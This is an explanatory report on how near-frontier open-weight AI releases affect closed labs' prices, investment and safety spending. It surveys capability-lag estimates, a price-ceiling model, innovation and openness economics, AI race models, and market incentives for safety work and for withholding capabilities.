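# How open-weight AI releases near the frontier affect closed labs' incentives and safety spending

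## Open-weight models, closed labs and how one affects the other

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download and run. The best-known commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, are closed, which means the companies keep the weights on machines they control and charge outsiders to send requests and get answers. A closed lab is a company that earns its money mainly by selling access to closed models.

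In the first years after ChatGPT's release, open-weight models were too weak to affect closed labs' business much. By late 2026, the strongest were a few months behind the best public closed models and cost far less to use. Such competition takes away some of a closed lab's power to set prices. It is much less clear whether it also causes the lab to lose investors, rush releases or cut back its safety work.

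### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Developers of "open" models vary in how much they release. The Brookings commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reserves "open source" for models whose training data and code are public along with the weights. Hardly any well-known release meets that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe required by the official open-source definition. Someone who has only the weights cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but what matters for prices is that they can run it, adapt it and, if the licence allows, sell it.

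A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests both open and closed models, notes that the developer of a closed model can still watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model after launch. Developers who publish the weights lose these controls, because people can remove the safeguards and pass copies on to private systems that no one monitors. They also cannot withdraw the model later to relieve the pressure it puts on prices, which fades only as better models make it obsolete.

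A third party needs little more than the downloaded weights and some servers to run an open-weight model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese model from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and ran it on its own cloud servers without using the developer's service. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced the developer's reported scores on two benchmarks. A cloud company does the same and sells access to the model. It paid nothing for training, so its costs are chips, electricity and some engineers. Its competitors can offer the identical model, so customers can easily switch if it charges much more than its running costs.

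Hosting open-weight models is already a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. A token is the unit in which companies measure and bill model use, and is about three quarters of an English word.

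Not every cloud company can host every open model, though, and prices may not stay close to running cost. Some licences restrict commercial use, as Gillin (2026) points out in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*. The research group Epoch AI lists DeepSeek V4 as unrestricted but Meta's Llama 2 as restricted. A model with trillions of parameters also needs data-centre hardware. And hosts undercut one another only while they have chips to spare. Two Epoch researchers estimate that the world's capacity to serve tokens is growing three to four times a year, while demand is growing around ten times (summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). If that is right, hosts of open models may be able to charge well above cost for a while.

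### How a closed lab earns and spends

A closed lab's two main sources of income are app subscriptions from people and companies, and per-token fees from software developers who build on its models. Its four large costs are inference, training, staff and safety work. Inference, which means running the model to answer requests, costs more as use grows. Training comes before the first sale and costs the same regardless of the number of customers. Safety work means testing for dangerous abilities before release, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and watching for misuse afterwards. It overlaps with the other three because it consists largely of salaries and computing time.

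Price matters so much because a price cut leaves the cost of inference unchanged and comes out of the money for everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab sells a million tokens for $10 and spends $4 serving them. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 60%, and the remaining $6 goes towards training, salaries, safety and profit. If an open-weight rival forces the price down to $7, serving still costs $4, so the gross margin drops to 43% and the $6 becomes $3. The 30% price cut has halved the money for everything else, unless customers buy a lot more tokens.

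Real figures are scarcer, but closed labs appear to have little profit with which to absorb price cuts. Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 reached $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Patience (2026), in the industry analyst's newsletter *Patience on AI*. That is an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, and a 10% price cut across the board would eliminate nearly all of it if usage and costs stayed the same. Usage would change, however, and Anthropic's revenue had just grown 45% in a single quarter, so this calculation is a measure of sensitivity to price, not a forecast.

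An open-weight model can do this damage even if few customers adopt it, because it limits how much a closed lab can charge before buyers switch. Patience writes that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price." A customer may get a discount from a closed lab just by threatening to leave.

### How near is "near the frontier"?

The height of the ceiling depends partly on how good the free alternative is. The usual measure is the capability lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. A near-frontier release is one with a lag of a few months. Published estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two to eight months, mostly because people measure different things.

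Epoch AI estimated on 29 May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind the best available models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They then found the most recent date on which the best available model was not significantly better. To test this, they resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If they had required a strictly higher score, the lag would have been six months.

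Mozilla's September 2026 edition estimates a similar lag, 4.4 months, by a different method. It uses data from METR, an independent evaluator that rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Mozilla's analysts fitted growth curves to this data and found that the lengths doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, task length grows in 4.4 months by a factor of about 1.74, which is the ratio the analysts give between closed and open models. Mozilla calls its analysis a "simplified reproduction" of METR's method, so it is too weak a basis for predicting that open models will catch up in under a year, as these rates would imply.

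*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, dated 3 December 2026. It takes each open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counts back to the day a public closed model first reached that score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew because 29 days passed without a better open model. A lag measured at release will therefore always look shorter than a daily average like Epoch's, and comparing the two directly is a mistake.

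Open models look further behind on tests that their developers cannot practise on. In April 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind US models, whereas its developer's own benchmark results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's staff chose their benchmarks in advance, included some that are not public, and fitted a model from educational testing, in which the chance that AI model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). Here θ is the AI model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two months later CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. Epoch AI concedes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public ones. Closed labs also hold back some of their strongest models, so public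 comparisons cannot include them.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by three to four months on mostly public measures and by six to eight months on stricter ones. The longer lag is probably the better guide to how much open models limit closed labs' prices when buyers need hard, unfamiliar work done. The shorter lag is probably the better guide for the many buyers who don't. One software founder told Gillin that companies using frontier models for routine agent work are paying for far more capability than they need.

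The evidence is mixed on whether the lag between closed and open models is shrinking. Epoch's average lag was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and later rose to four. AISI found that the lag on hacking tasks fell from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven, though *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch, still put it at the upper end of that range. Cloutier and colleagues instead measure how long a closed lab's lead lasts after it introduces a new kind of ability. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first "reasoning" model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first dependable agent. This measure is perhaps the most useful for a closed lab's financial planning, since it approximates how long the lab can charge a premium for something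 new. However, it is based on three eras and depends on where the analysts chose to begin each one.

Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number for the gap between open and closed models leaves out a good deal. Kimi K3 is a good example. When it was announced, it topped a public leaderboard for building web pages, ahead of the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3*, 2026). A week later, the British and American institutes reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5.

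### The releases that matter here

Seven releases supply most of the evidence.

| Weights public | Model | Developer | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta (US) | About half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's combined score in tests by Cloutier and colleagues |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 days behind, by Raschka's count |
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | Nine points below GPT-5, out two days later, on Epoch AI's index |
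| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek (China) | About eight months behind, according to CAISI |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | About six months behind, according to CAISI |
| 27 July 2026 (announced 16 July) | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 95 days behind, by Raschka's count |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | The most capable US open-weight model to date, according to Meta |

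Llama 2 is included as a baseline, since it was far behind the frontier. The eleven days between Kimi K3's announcement and the release of its weights complicate studies of market reactions, because investors learned of the model on the first date but hosts could use it only from the second. Lag behind the frontier does not alone determine how much a release matters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, closer than R1 was six months later, but people remember R1 for the fall in share prices. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, are too recent to have left much of a record.

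### Why give a model away?

Companies publish near-frontier models, despite the expense of training them, partly because they can sell services around them. Brookings lists adapting the model for particular customers, hosting it, and building agents on top of it. Revenue is modest so far. In July 2026, Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for about a third of real-world AI use and 4% of the revenue.

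A developer that is behind also has less to lose by releasing its weights, because customers won't pay much extra for a second-best closed model. If the model is open, it can become the one everybody builds on. Investors may pay for that position long before customers do. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and CAISI records that its market value rose from $7 billion at its January 2026 listing to $65 billion by mid-July.

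Other companies profit from cheap models without selling any. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and in September 2026 agreed to pay nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face. Amazon rents out computing power. Meta makes its money from advertising. It released Muse Spark Open three days after a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, and Patience observes that Meta makes no money directly from either. OpenAI's gpt-oss fits a different pattern, in which a closed lab gives away a model clearly weaker than the one it is about to sell. These motives are inferences from how each company makes money. They matter because a developer that profits from low model prices will not stop releasing models when prices fall.

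### From a release to a safety budget

The worry about safety assumes that an open-weight release lowers prices, that lower prices cut closed labs' expected profit, that lower expected profit changes their investment, and that the resulting strain changes release dates and then safety effort. Outsiders can observe some of these effects far better than others.

1. From release to prices. Labs and hosts publish their price lists, and some services that route requests between models publish usage. The difficulty is the cause, since better chips and software also make tokens cheaper.
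2. From prices to expected profit. Nobody can observe an expectation. The share prices of listed chip and cloud companies are the nearest substitute, and they fell after both DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares at the time.
3. From expected profit to investment. Large companies report their capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as chips and data centres) every quarter. What they would have spent without the release appears nowhere.
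4. From investment to release dates. Launch days are public. The day a model finished training usually isn't, so the time left for testing is often an estimate.
5. From release dates to safety effort. Labs publish safety policies and some test results. Money, staff hours and computing time are mostly out of sight, and a lab can shorten a round of testing without changing a line in its accounts.

Any step in this causal chain can also fail or have a different effect. Lower token prices may increase usage enough to raise profit. A lab with less money may release models less often, which would give its testers more time.

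Competition between closed labs is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would cut prices and hurry releases against one another even if no one released open weights. Changes that cluster after the dates in the table would point to open weights in particular, as would changes concentrated in the work open models do best. Kimi K3 led in building web pages, but on expert-graded professional work Mozilla lists it 92 points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on a chess-style rating. If open weights drive prices, closed labs should be discounting web-page building sooner and more deeply than professional work.

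## What economic theory predicts for prices, investment and safety effort

### The price ceiling

A buyer choosing between a closed model and an open-weight one compares what each would leave them with after they have paid for it. Suppose the closed model is worth V to the buyer. The best open model is worth v, and a hosting company charges p for it, so the buyer comes out ahead by v − p. The closed lab must offer at least as good a deal, which means that its price P has to satisfy V − P ≥ v − p. Rearranging gives the price ceiling:

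P ≤ p + (V − v)

In words, the buyer pays at most the open model's price plus the value of the closed model's extra quality.

The lab in the earlier example charged $10 per million tokens and spent $4 serving them. If its model is worth $14 per million tokens to every buyer, and the best open model is worth $5 and sells for $1, the lab's price ceiling is 1 + (14 − 5), or $10. If a developer then publishes an open model worth $8, which hosts also sell for $1, the ceiling drops to $7. The lab's gross profit halves, from $6 to $3 per million tokens, even though its model is as good as before and no customer has left.

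The release's effect on the lab's incentive to build a better model is less obvious. *how do open ai models affect incentive to race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers a single closed lab with identical customers. It assumes that a model that costs c to train is worth f(c) a day to each customer. If the best open model cost x and the lab's model cost y, the lab can charge each customer f(y) − f(x) a day. Upgrading to a model of cost z raises that price by f(z) − f(y), which doesn't depend on x because the open model lowers the price of the old and new closed models by the same amount. But once the open model overtakes the lab's existing model, the existing model earns nothing, and further open progress reduces what the upgrade could earn.

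The essay leaves out the cost of serving customers. When that cost is included, the turning point comes earlier, as the table shows for the same lab. The lab's upgraded model would be worth $17 and also cost $4 to serve, and the lab stops selling a model whose ceiling is below $4.

| Value of the best open model | Gross profit on existing model | Gross profit on upgraded model | Gain from upgrading |
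|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $6 | $9 | $3 |
| $8 | $3 | $6 | $3 |
| $12 | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| $15 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The gain starts to shrink when the open model is worth $11 and disappears at $14, when the open model is as good as the lab's existing one. So a release can greatly reduce a lab's profit before it weakens the lab's incentive to upgrade. A newcomer's incentive weakens sooner because it has no existing profit to subtract. Its reward for training the $17 model already falls from $9 to $6 in the second row.

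One unconvinced reader of the essay replied that startup founders strongly believe in their own success, so poor profit prospects would take a long time to slow them down, and meanwhile they would hurry to stay ahead. Another pointed out that a government may care much more about its lead over other countries than about revenue.

Kimi K3 is a useful test of the assumption that all customers are identical. It led at building web pages but trailed badly on professional work, so V − v was around zero for buyers who wanted web pages and large for those who wanted professional work. A lab with a single price list can't charge both groups the most they would pay. It has to lose the web-page builders, give everyone a discount, or sell a cheaper model alongside its best one.

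The other doubtful assumption is that there is only one closed lab. With several, each lab's ceiling depends on the best deal buyers can get elsewhere, whether from an open model or another closed lab. Suppose a second closed lab sells a model worth $13 for $8, which leaves the buyer $5 ahead. The old open model left the buyer only $4 ahead, so the second lab's offer set the first lab's ceiling at $9 before the release, and the release lowers it by $2 instead of $3. If the second lab had already cut its price to $6, the release would change nothing. A fall in closed labs' prices after a release is therefore weak evidence that the release caused it, unless open models had become the better deal for those buyers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) provides some evidence that buyers make this comparison, reporting that the split between open and closed models in one marketplace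 fluctuates with their relative price and capabilities.

### Less profit or a closer rival

People who expect open weights to slow AI investment rely on an argument that goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Griffith and Van Reenen trace its history in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (2021). Schumpeter held that firms pay for research because they expect unusually high profits for a time afterwards, and that competition removes this reward. He also thought competition leaves firms with less money to invest. The second argument holds only if financial markets are imperfect, since otherwise a firm with a profitable idea could borrow.

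Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a firm's incentive to innovate depends on how much innovating would raise its profit. A monopolist already earns a lot, and much of the profit from a new product only replaces profit from the old one. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist also has more to lose if an outsider innovates first. The two firms would then share the market and together earn less than the monopolist did alone, so the monopolist will outbid the outsider for the innovation.

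Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, fit these effects into one model, in which the result depends on how close the firms are in technology. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two firms with equally good technology earn $4 each, and either would earn $10 if it got a step ahead. Innovating is then worth $6. If fiercer competition cuts their profit to $1 each but a leader's only to $9, because customers still want the better product, innovating is worth $8. Aghion and colleagues describe this as escaping competition. But for a firm that is a step behind and earning nothing, fiercer competition reduces the value of drawing level from $4 to $1.

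Across a whole economy, the two effects produce an inverted U, in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls. Aghion and colleagues looked for this curve in data on 311 firms listed in London, covering 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those cited by later patents, and competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were after subtracting the cost of capital. Innovation peaked at a margin of about 5%. Because successful innovators might themselves have changed the amount of competition, the researchers also used changes in competition caused by privatisations, European trade reforms and competition rulings, and found a curve of the same shape. When they replaced patents with research spending, which is closer to what investors in AI ask about, the curve looked similar, but the sample was smaller and the result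 was not statistically significant.

Anthropic's 11% adjusted operating margin is above the curve's 5% turning point, but this is weak evidence that more competition would still increase innovation in AI. The 5% is an industry average after a charge of 8.5% a year on capital, and AI includes companies that are losing money. The distinction between level firms and laggards applies better to AI. A near-frontier release brings a follower closer to the leading closed labs and makes competition fiercer, and both give the leaders more reason to get ahead again. A second-tier closed lab whose best model is no better than the free one can expect much less profit from catching up with the leaders. The theory would therefore predict that the leaders invest more while weaker closed labs drop out, specialise or publish their own weights. Similarly, Aghion and colleagues found that leaders and followers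 were further apart on average in more competitive industries.

This model assumes that firms innovate for the profit they can earn on the product, so it is a poor guide to how developers that give their products away, such as Meta and Z.ai, will respond to competition. For closed labs, the prediction also depends on debt. In a working-paper version, Aghion and colleagues predict that pressure from debt may make firms innovate more, especially where competition is weak, whereas Schumpeter worried that firms with less money would innovate less.

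Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, reaches no general answer on whether openness speeds up AI. Losing monopoly profits reduces the incentive to invest, but developers can still gain from a short head start and from selling related services, and researchers still want to publish. Sharing code and ideas also saves other developers from duplicating work. Bostrom mostly means openness about algorithms and source code. A weights-only release shares less of these, so it probably saves other developers less work than Bostrom describes.

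### Why a developer chooses to be open, and what rules would change

So far this section has treated the open model as given. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues study how a developer sets its price and openness when it expects a competitor later. In the first of two periods, an incumbent developer chooses a licence fee and how open to make its model. A deployer, a company that builds an application on that model, then decides how much effort to put into adapting it. In the second period, an entrant offers another model and the deployer may switch.

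Two kinds of knowledge affect that later choice. The deployer learns how to work with the incumbent's model by using it, and this makes staying cheaper. Whatever the incumbent has published, such as tools and configurations, lowers the cost of adapting its own model but also makes the entrant's model easier to adopt. The incumbent's best strategy depends on how strong the deployer's learning is:

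- If learning is weak, the incumbent will lose the deployer anyway. It is fully open, to encourage use, and charges a high fee while it can. Xu and colleagues call this Harvest.
- If learning is stronger, the incumbent keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make switching harder (Defend).
- If learning is very strong, the incumbent cuts its fee and becomes more open again, though not fully. The deployer uses the model more, and the experience it builds up keeps it from leaving (Dominate).

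A rule that forces full openness can therefore backfire. An incumbent that would have charged a low fee can no longer keep the deployer, so it switches to Harvest and raises the fee. The deployer may then adapt the model less than before, despite the extra openness. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the first-period welfare loss exceeds the second-period gain from easier switching. Subsidies for using AI can also backfire by prompting the incumbent to raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

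A closed lab that expects a strong open model next year has a reason to cut prices now to get customers used to its own model. Comparing prices just before and just after the release would miss any such cut and underestimate the release's effect on prices.

However, the theory only partly fits real open-weight releases. Harvest combines full openness with a high fee, which is hard to achieve with downloadable weights because other hosts can usually run the model without paying its developer. Alibaba charges for running its open Qwen models, but it competes with those hosts. Experience may also transfer between models more easily than the main version of the theory assumes. The coding tool Cursor, for instance, combines models from several developers. When Xu and colleagues let deployers keep their experience when switching models, it became harder for the incumbent to keep customers, and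 the openness trap could disappear. Xu and colleagues also hold each model's quality fixed, so their theory can't predict whether a release makes labs train better models.

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a game in which each developer wants to maximise its own progress minus that of its best competitor. Publishing a model brings the developer outside contributions and a better reputation, but it also helps competitors. If everyone else stays closed, a developer should publish when its own benefit is larger than the improvement in its best competitor's position. For example, if publishing is worth 1 point to a developer that is far behind, and would help the leader by only 0.3 points, the developer gains by publishing. A leader with the same benefit should keep its model closed if publishing would give the runner-up 2 points. This matches DeepSeek and Moonshot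 publishing while Anthropic does not, and it can accommodate gpt-oss, which OpenAI published when it was about to launch something better.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a regulator sets a threshold for openness and a penalty for models that fall short of it. Such a threshold matters for laws like the EU's AI Act, which exempts models from some duties if they are open enough to qualify as open-source. A general-purpose developer then picks a level of openness, and a specialist company decides whether to adopt the model and how much to improve it. More openness reduces the developer's direct revenue but improves its reputation and lowers its hosting costs. Without regulation, developers in the game tend to keep strong models closed, because a strong model sells without a specialist's help. The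 model's initial quality determines whether a higher penalty or a stricter threshold has more effect.

The open release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, about two months behind the frontier, is hard for Qiu and colleagues to explain, because a model that strong should have been worth selling. They could assume a very large reputational benefit, but that would stretch the term to include investors' enthusiasm and perhaps government support. A rule designed around ordinary commercial motives might have little effect on a developer that releases models for those reasons.

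### A race in which safety costs speed

Unlike these models, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes safety effort and makes it the main choice. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s and the highest score wins, so adding safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

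A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

The model is simplest to apply when every team knows every other team's capability. If the leader is ahead of the second team by D and chooses safety s, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety below s − D. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of at most s − D, so winning is worth at most that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is D/e, or 1 if D is larger than e.

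With a lead of D = 0.2 and stakes of e = 0.5, the leader's safety is D/e = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If an open-weight release halves the lead to 0.1 and leaves the stakes unchanged, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. But if the release also makes winning less valuable, so that e falls to 0.2, safety rises to 0.5. If e falls only to 0.25, safety stays at 0.4. A release reduces safety if it shrinks the lead by a larger proportion than it shrinks the stakes.

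Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same e, but the calculation above uses only the second team's. In this model, a release that ruins the leader's profits therefore does not improve safety unless it also makes the runner-up less keen to win. If the two leading teams are both closed labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, an open model some months behind them may leave D unchanged and lower what each could earn by winning, so safety could improve. If the open-weight developer is the runner-up, the release is more likely to reduce D.

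A release may not lower e. Suppose two closed labs, with the profits from the table above, sell to separate groups of customers, so that only the open model limits their prices. The winner of the race has the $17 model and the loser has the $14 one. When the open model is worth $5, they earn $9 and $6, so losing costs a third of the prize. When it is worth $8, they earn $6 and $3, so losing costs half. At $12 the loser earns nothing, so losing costs all of it. For a lab that cares only about profit and would earn nothing in a disaster, e is this fraction, so it rises from 0.33 to 0.5 to 1 even as the prize shrinks in dollars. For a lab whose leaders care much more about avoiding a disaster than about profit, e would barely change, because a few dollars matter little to them compared with a disaster. The common claim that open weights calm the race by making it less profitable depends on the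 labs being of this second kind, or on the prize collapsing for winners and losers alike.

A release may also change the number of teams and what they know about one another. To calculate the risk before anyone's capability is known, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. When capabilities will be public and μ is smaller than e, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). For μ = 0.4 and e = 0.5, that is 73% with two teams and 87% with five, so a release that lets three more teams join a two-team race would raise the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

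With two teams and the same numbers, the risk is lowest, at 60%, when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It is 82% if teams know only their own capability and 73% if they know everyone's. Labs normally know their own models best. Open weights let anyone measure the developer's latest public model, which moves the race part of the way from the 82% case towards the 73% one. The difference in risk between those two cases shrinks as e rises and disappears at e = 1. Closed labs also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so the leaders' full capabilities remain hidden. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this secrecy in a newer race model, where competitors can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay.

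### How much a real release resembles the race

The assumption of a single winner is the hardest to reconcile with the market. Open and closed developers have sold side by side for years, and by Mozilla's estimate they split the market, with open models getting a third of use but 4% of revenue. Some race models depend heavily on this assumption. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms deploy as fast as possible even when they expect to lose money, because the winner takes a large prize and later firms get little. A catastrophe would harm every firm equally whoever caused it, so that harm cancels out of their decisions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which is about countries, lets the winner's advantage vary. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W runs from 0 to 1 and plays much the same role as e. For today's commercial releases, W looks well below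 1. People who expect superhuman AI to give one company or country a decisive lead would put W much higher and say that current market shares are poor evidence about that.

A second assumption is that the race happens once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that in such a static race, teams have no chance to watch each other and coordinate over time. In its own model, when disaster risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. Open-weight releases lower profits, which makes this situation more likely. But the open-weight developers would also have to stop, and those that benefit from cheap models have less reason to.

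Armstrong and colleagues also assume that risk depends only on the winner's safety. That is reasonable if the first powerful AI determines the outcome, but it describes an open-weight release poorly, because the runner-up's model is also in use and people can remove its safeguards. A release could therefore make the leader more careful and still raise the total risk.

Whether safety work slows a developer down depends on the kind of work. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities delays its launch, so the race model fits this kind best. Bostrom's example is a safety method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a lead of less than six months would have to skip the method or lose its lead. If the shorter estimates of the capability lag are right, open-weight developers alone could force that choice on a closed lab. Bostrom also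 considers precautions that make a system slower or less capable. A developer can take these and keep its lead only if it is far enough ahead.

Falling behind may matter more than having a narrow lead, judging by the main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). The outcome of the underlying game depends heavily on the maximum chance that unsafe development causes a disaster. If both players must choose between always developing safely and always developing unsafely, both end up unsafe when that chance is below about 52% and safe when it is above about 92%. In between, either outcome is stable, and each player's best choice is to do what the other does. A release that convinces one lab that its competitors are cutting corners could then tip both from safe to unsafe, even if the dangers and rewards haven't changed. Real labs differ from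 these players in many ways. For example, their staff may refuse to cut corners.

### Safety that customers pay for

Some safety work makes a product easier to sell. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this kind in a supply chain with one AI provider and several competing businesses that use its model. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation, and the provider does not. The companies move in this order:

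1. The provider enters the market and decides how much safety training to do, measured in data points.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ

N is the effective amount of safety data behind the agency's chatbot. The agency contributes k data points, and n is the provider's contribution plus one, to account for the model's basic safety. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for a travel agency's particular work. The term a is the cost that remains with perfect training, b scales the penalty for imperfect training, and β determines how quickly more data reduces accidents. At β = 1, doubling N halves the penalty.

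Tsoy finds that the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it sell more, but some of the sales it gains come from competing agencies and cancel out across the industry. With five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the formulas give each agency a target for N about 53% above the level that maximises the industry's profit. The same target is about 3% below the level that would be best if consumers' benefits from the market were also counted, and that benchmark still excludes harm to consumers from accidents.

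The provider's safety training helps all the agencies, but the provider receives only part of the benefit, through the fees it negotiates. Suppose it receives half, fees are a fixed subscription, ρ is 0.5, and the agencies still add their own data. The provider then buys a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry as a whole. The provider doesn't always under-invest, though, because agencies that compete on safety will pay more for it, which raises the provider's investment.

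In an appendix, Tsoy considers several providers, the threat of a new one, and open-weight models. With several providers, an agency that can't agree on a fee with one can go to another, as long as switching isn't so easy that price competition drives them all out of the market. An open-weight model gives the agency a similar alternative. In both cases the fee falls, but the provider's safety investment stays the same. Much as with upgrades in the price-ceiling example, the alternative lowers what the provider can charge by a fixed amount, however safe its model is, so an extra unit of safety brings in as much as before.

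If this is right, open weights could reduce closed labs' margins without affecting this part of their safety budgets. However, the result assumes that the provider can always pay for a worthwhile investment. Schumpeter's point about money applies when a lab funds safety work from current revenue or its investors have become nervous, because it may then cut work that would have paid for itself. If fees fall so far that the provider can't cover its costs, it leaves the market and its safety investment ends.

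Agencies that do switch to an open model generally end up with less safety in total, because they no longer benefit from the closed provider's training. This result follows from Tsoy's assumption that the open model has only the basic level of safety. That assumption is too pessimistic for gpt-oss and other releases whose developers have done serious safety training, though the developer still can't be counted on to fix an agency's copy after an accident.

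Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic language and bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful, whereas the race model assumes a trade-off. Each assumption can be right about a different part of the same lab's work. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives accurate advice, but it gains very little from knowing that the provider spent an extra month checking whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. If competition from open weights does reduce safety effort, these theories suggest the cuts would fall first on slow testing for rare and severe dangers.

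### Withholding what others have published

Closed labs also spend money and give up some sales to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. These restrictions achieve less if those people can find a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this by giving each group of users a rate λ at which its members obtain an adequate substitute, whether by theft, distillation, their own research or someone else's release. The chance that a member still has no substitute after t years is exp(−λt).

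Commey assumes, rather than estimates, a baseline rate of 0.95 a year at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute for a restricted AI capability. At that rate, 39% of them would still lack a substitute after one year. If a near-frontier release doubled the rate, the figure would be 15%, so a lab's restriction would be keeping the capability from fewer than half as many attackers. Commey describes a private lab as maximising its profit minus some fraction of the harm that results from its decisions. Such a lab would give up less profit to maintain a restriction that prevents less harm, even if its prices had not changed. Open weights can therefore weaken safety effort without competing for the lab's customers.

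The effect differs between attackers. Opportunistic ones, who would never have stolen or built a model, gain access at a rate near zero until somebody publishes the weights. They may also be the ones a release's built-in safeguards still deter, since removing them takes some skill. Commey's model doesn't by itself favour publishing or withholding. If defenders, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software, find substitutes more slowly than attackers do, restricting an AI model delays the defenders more.

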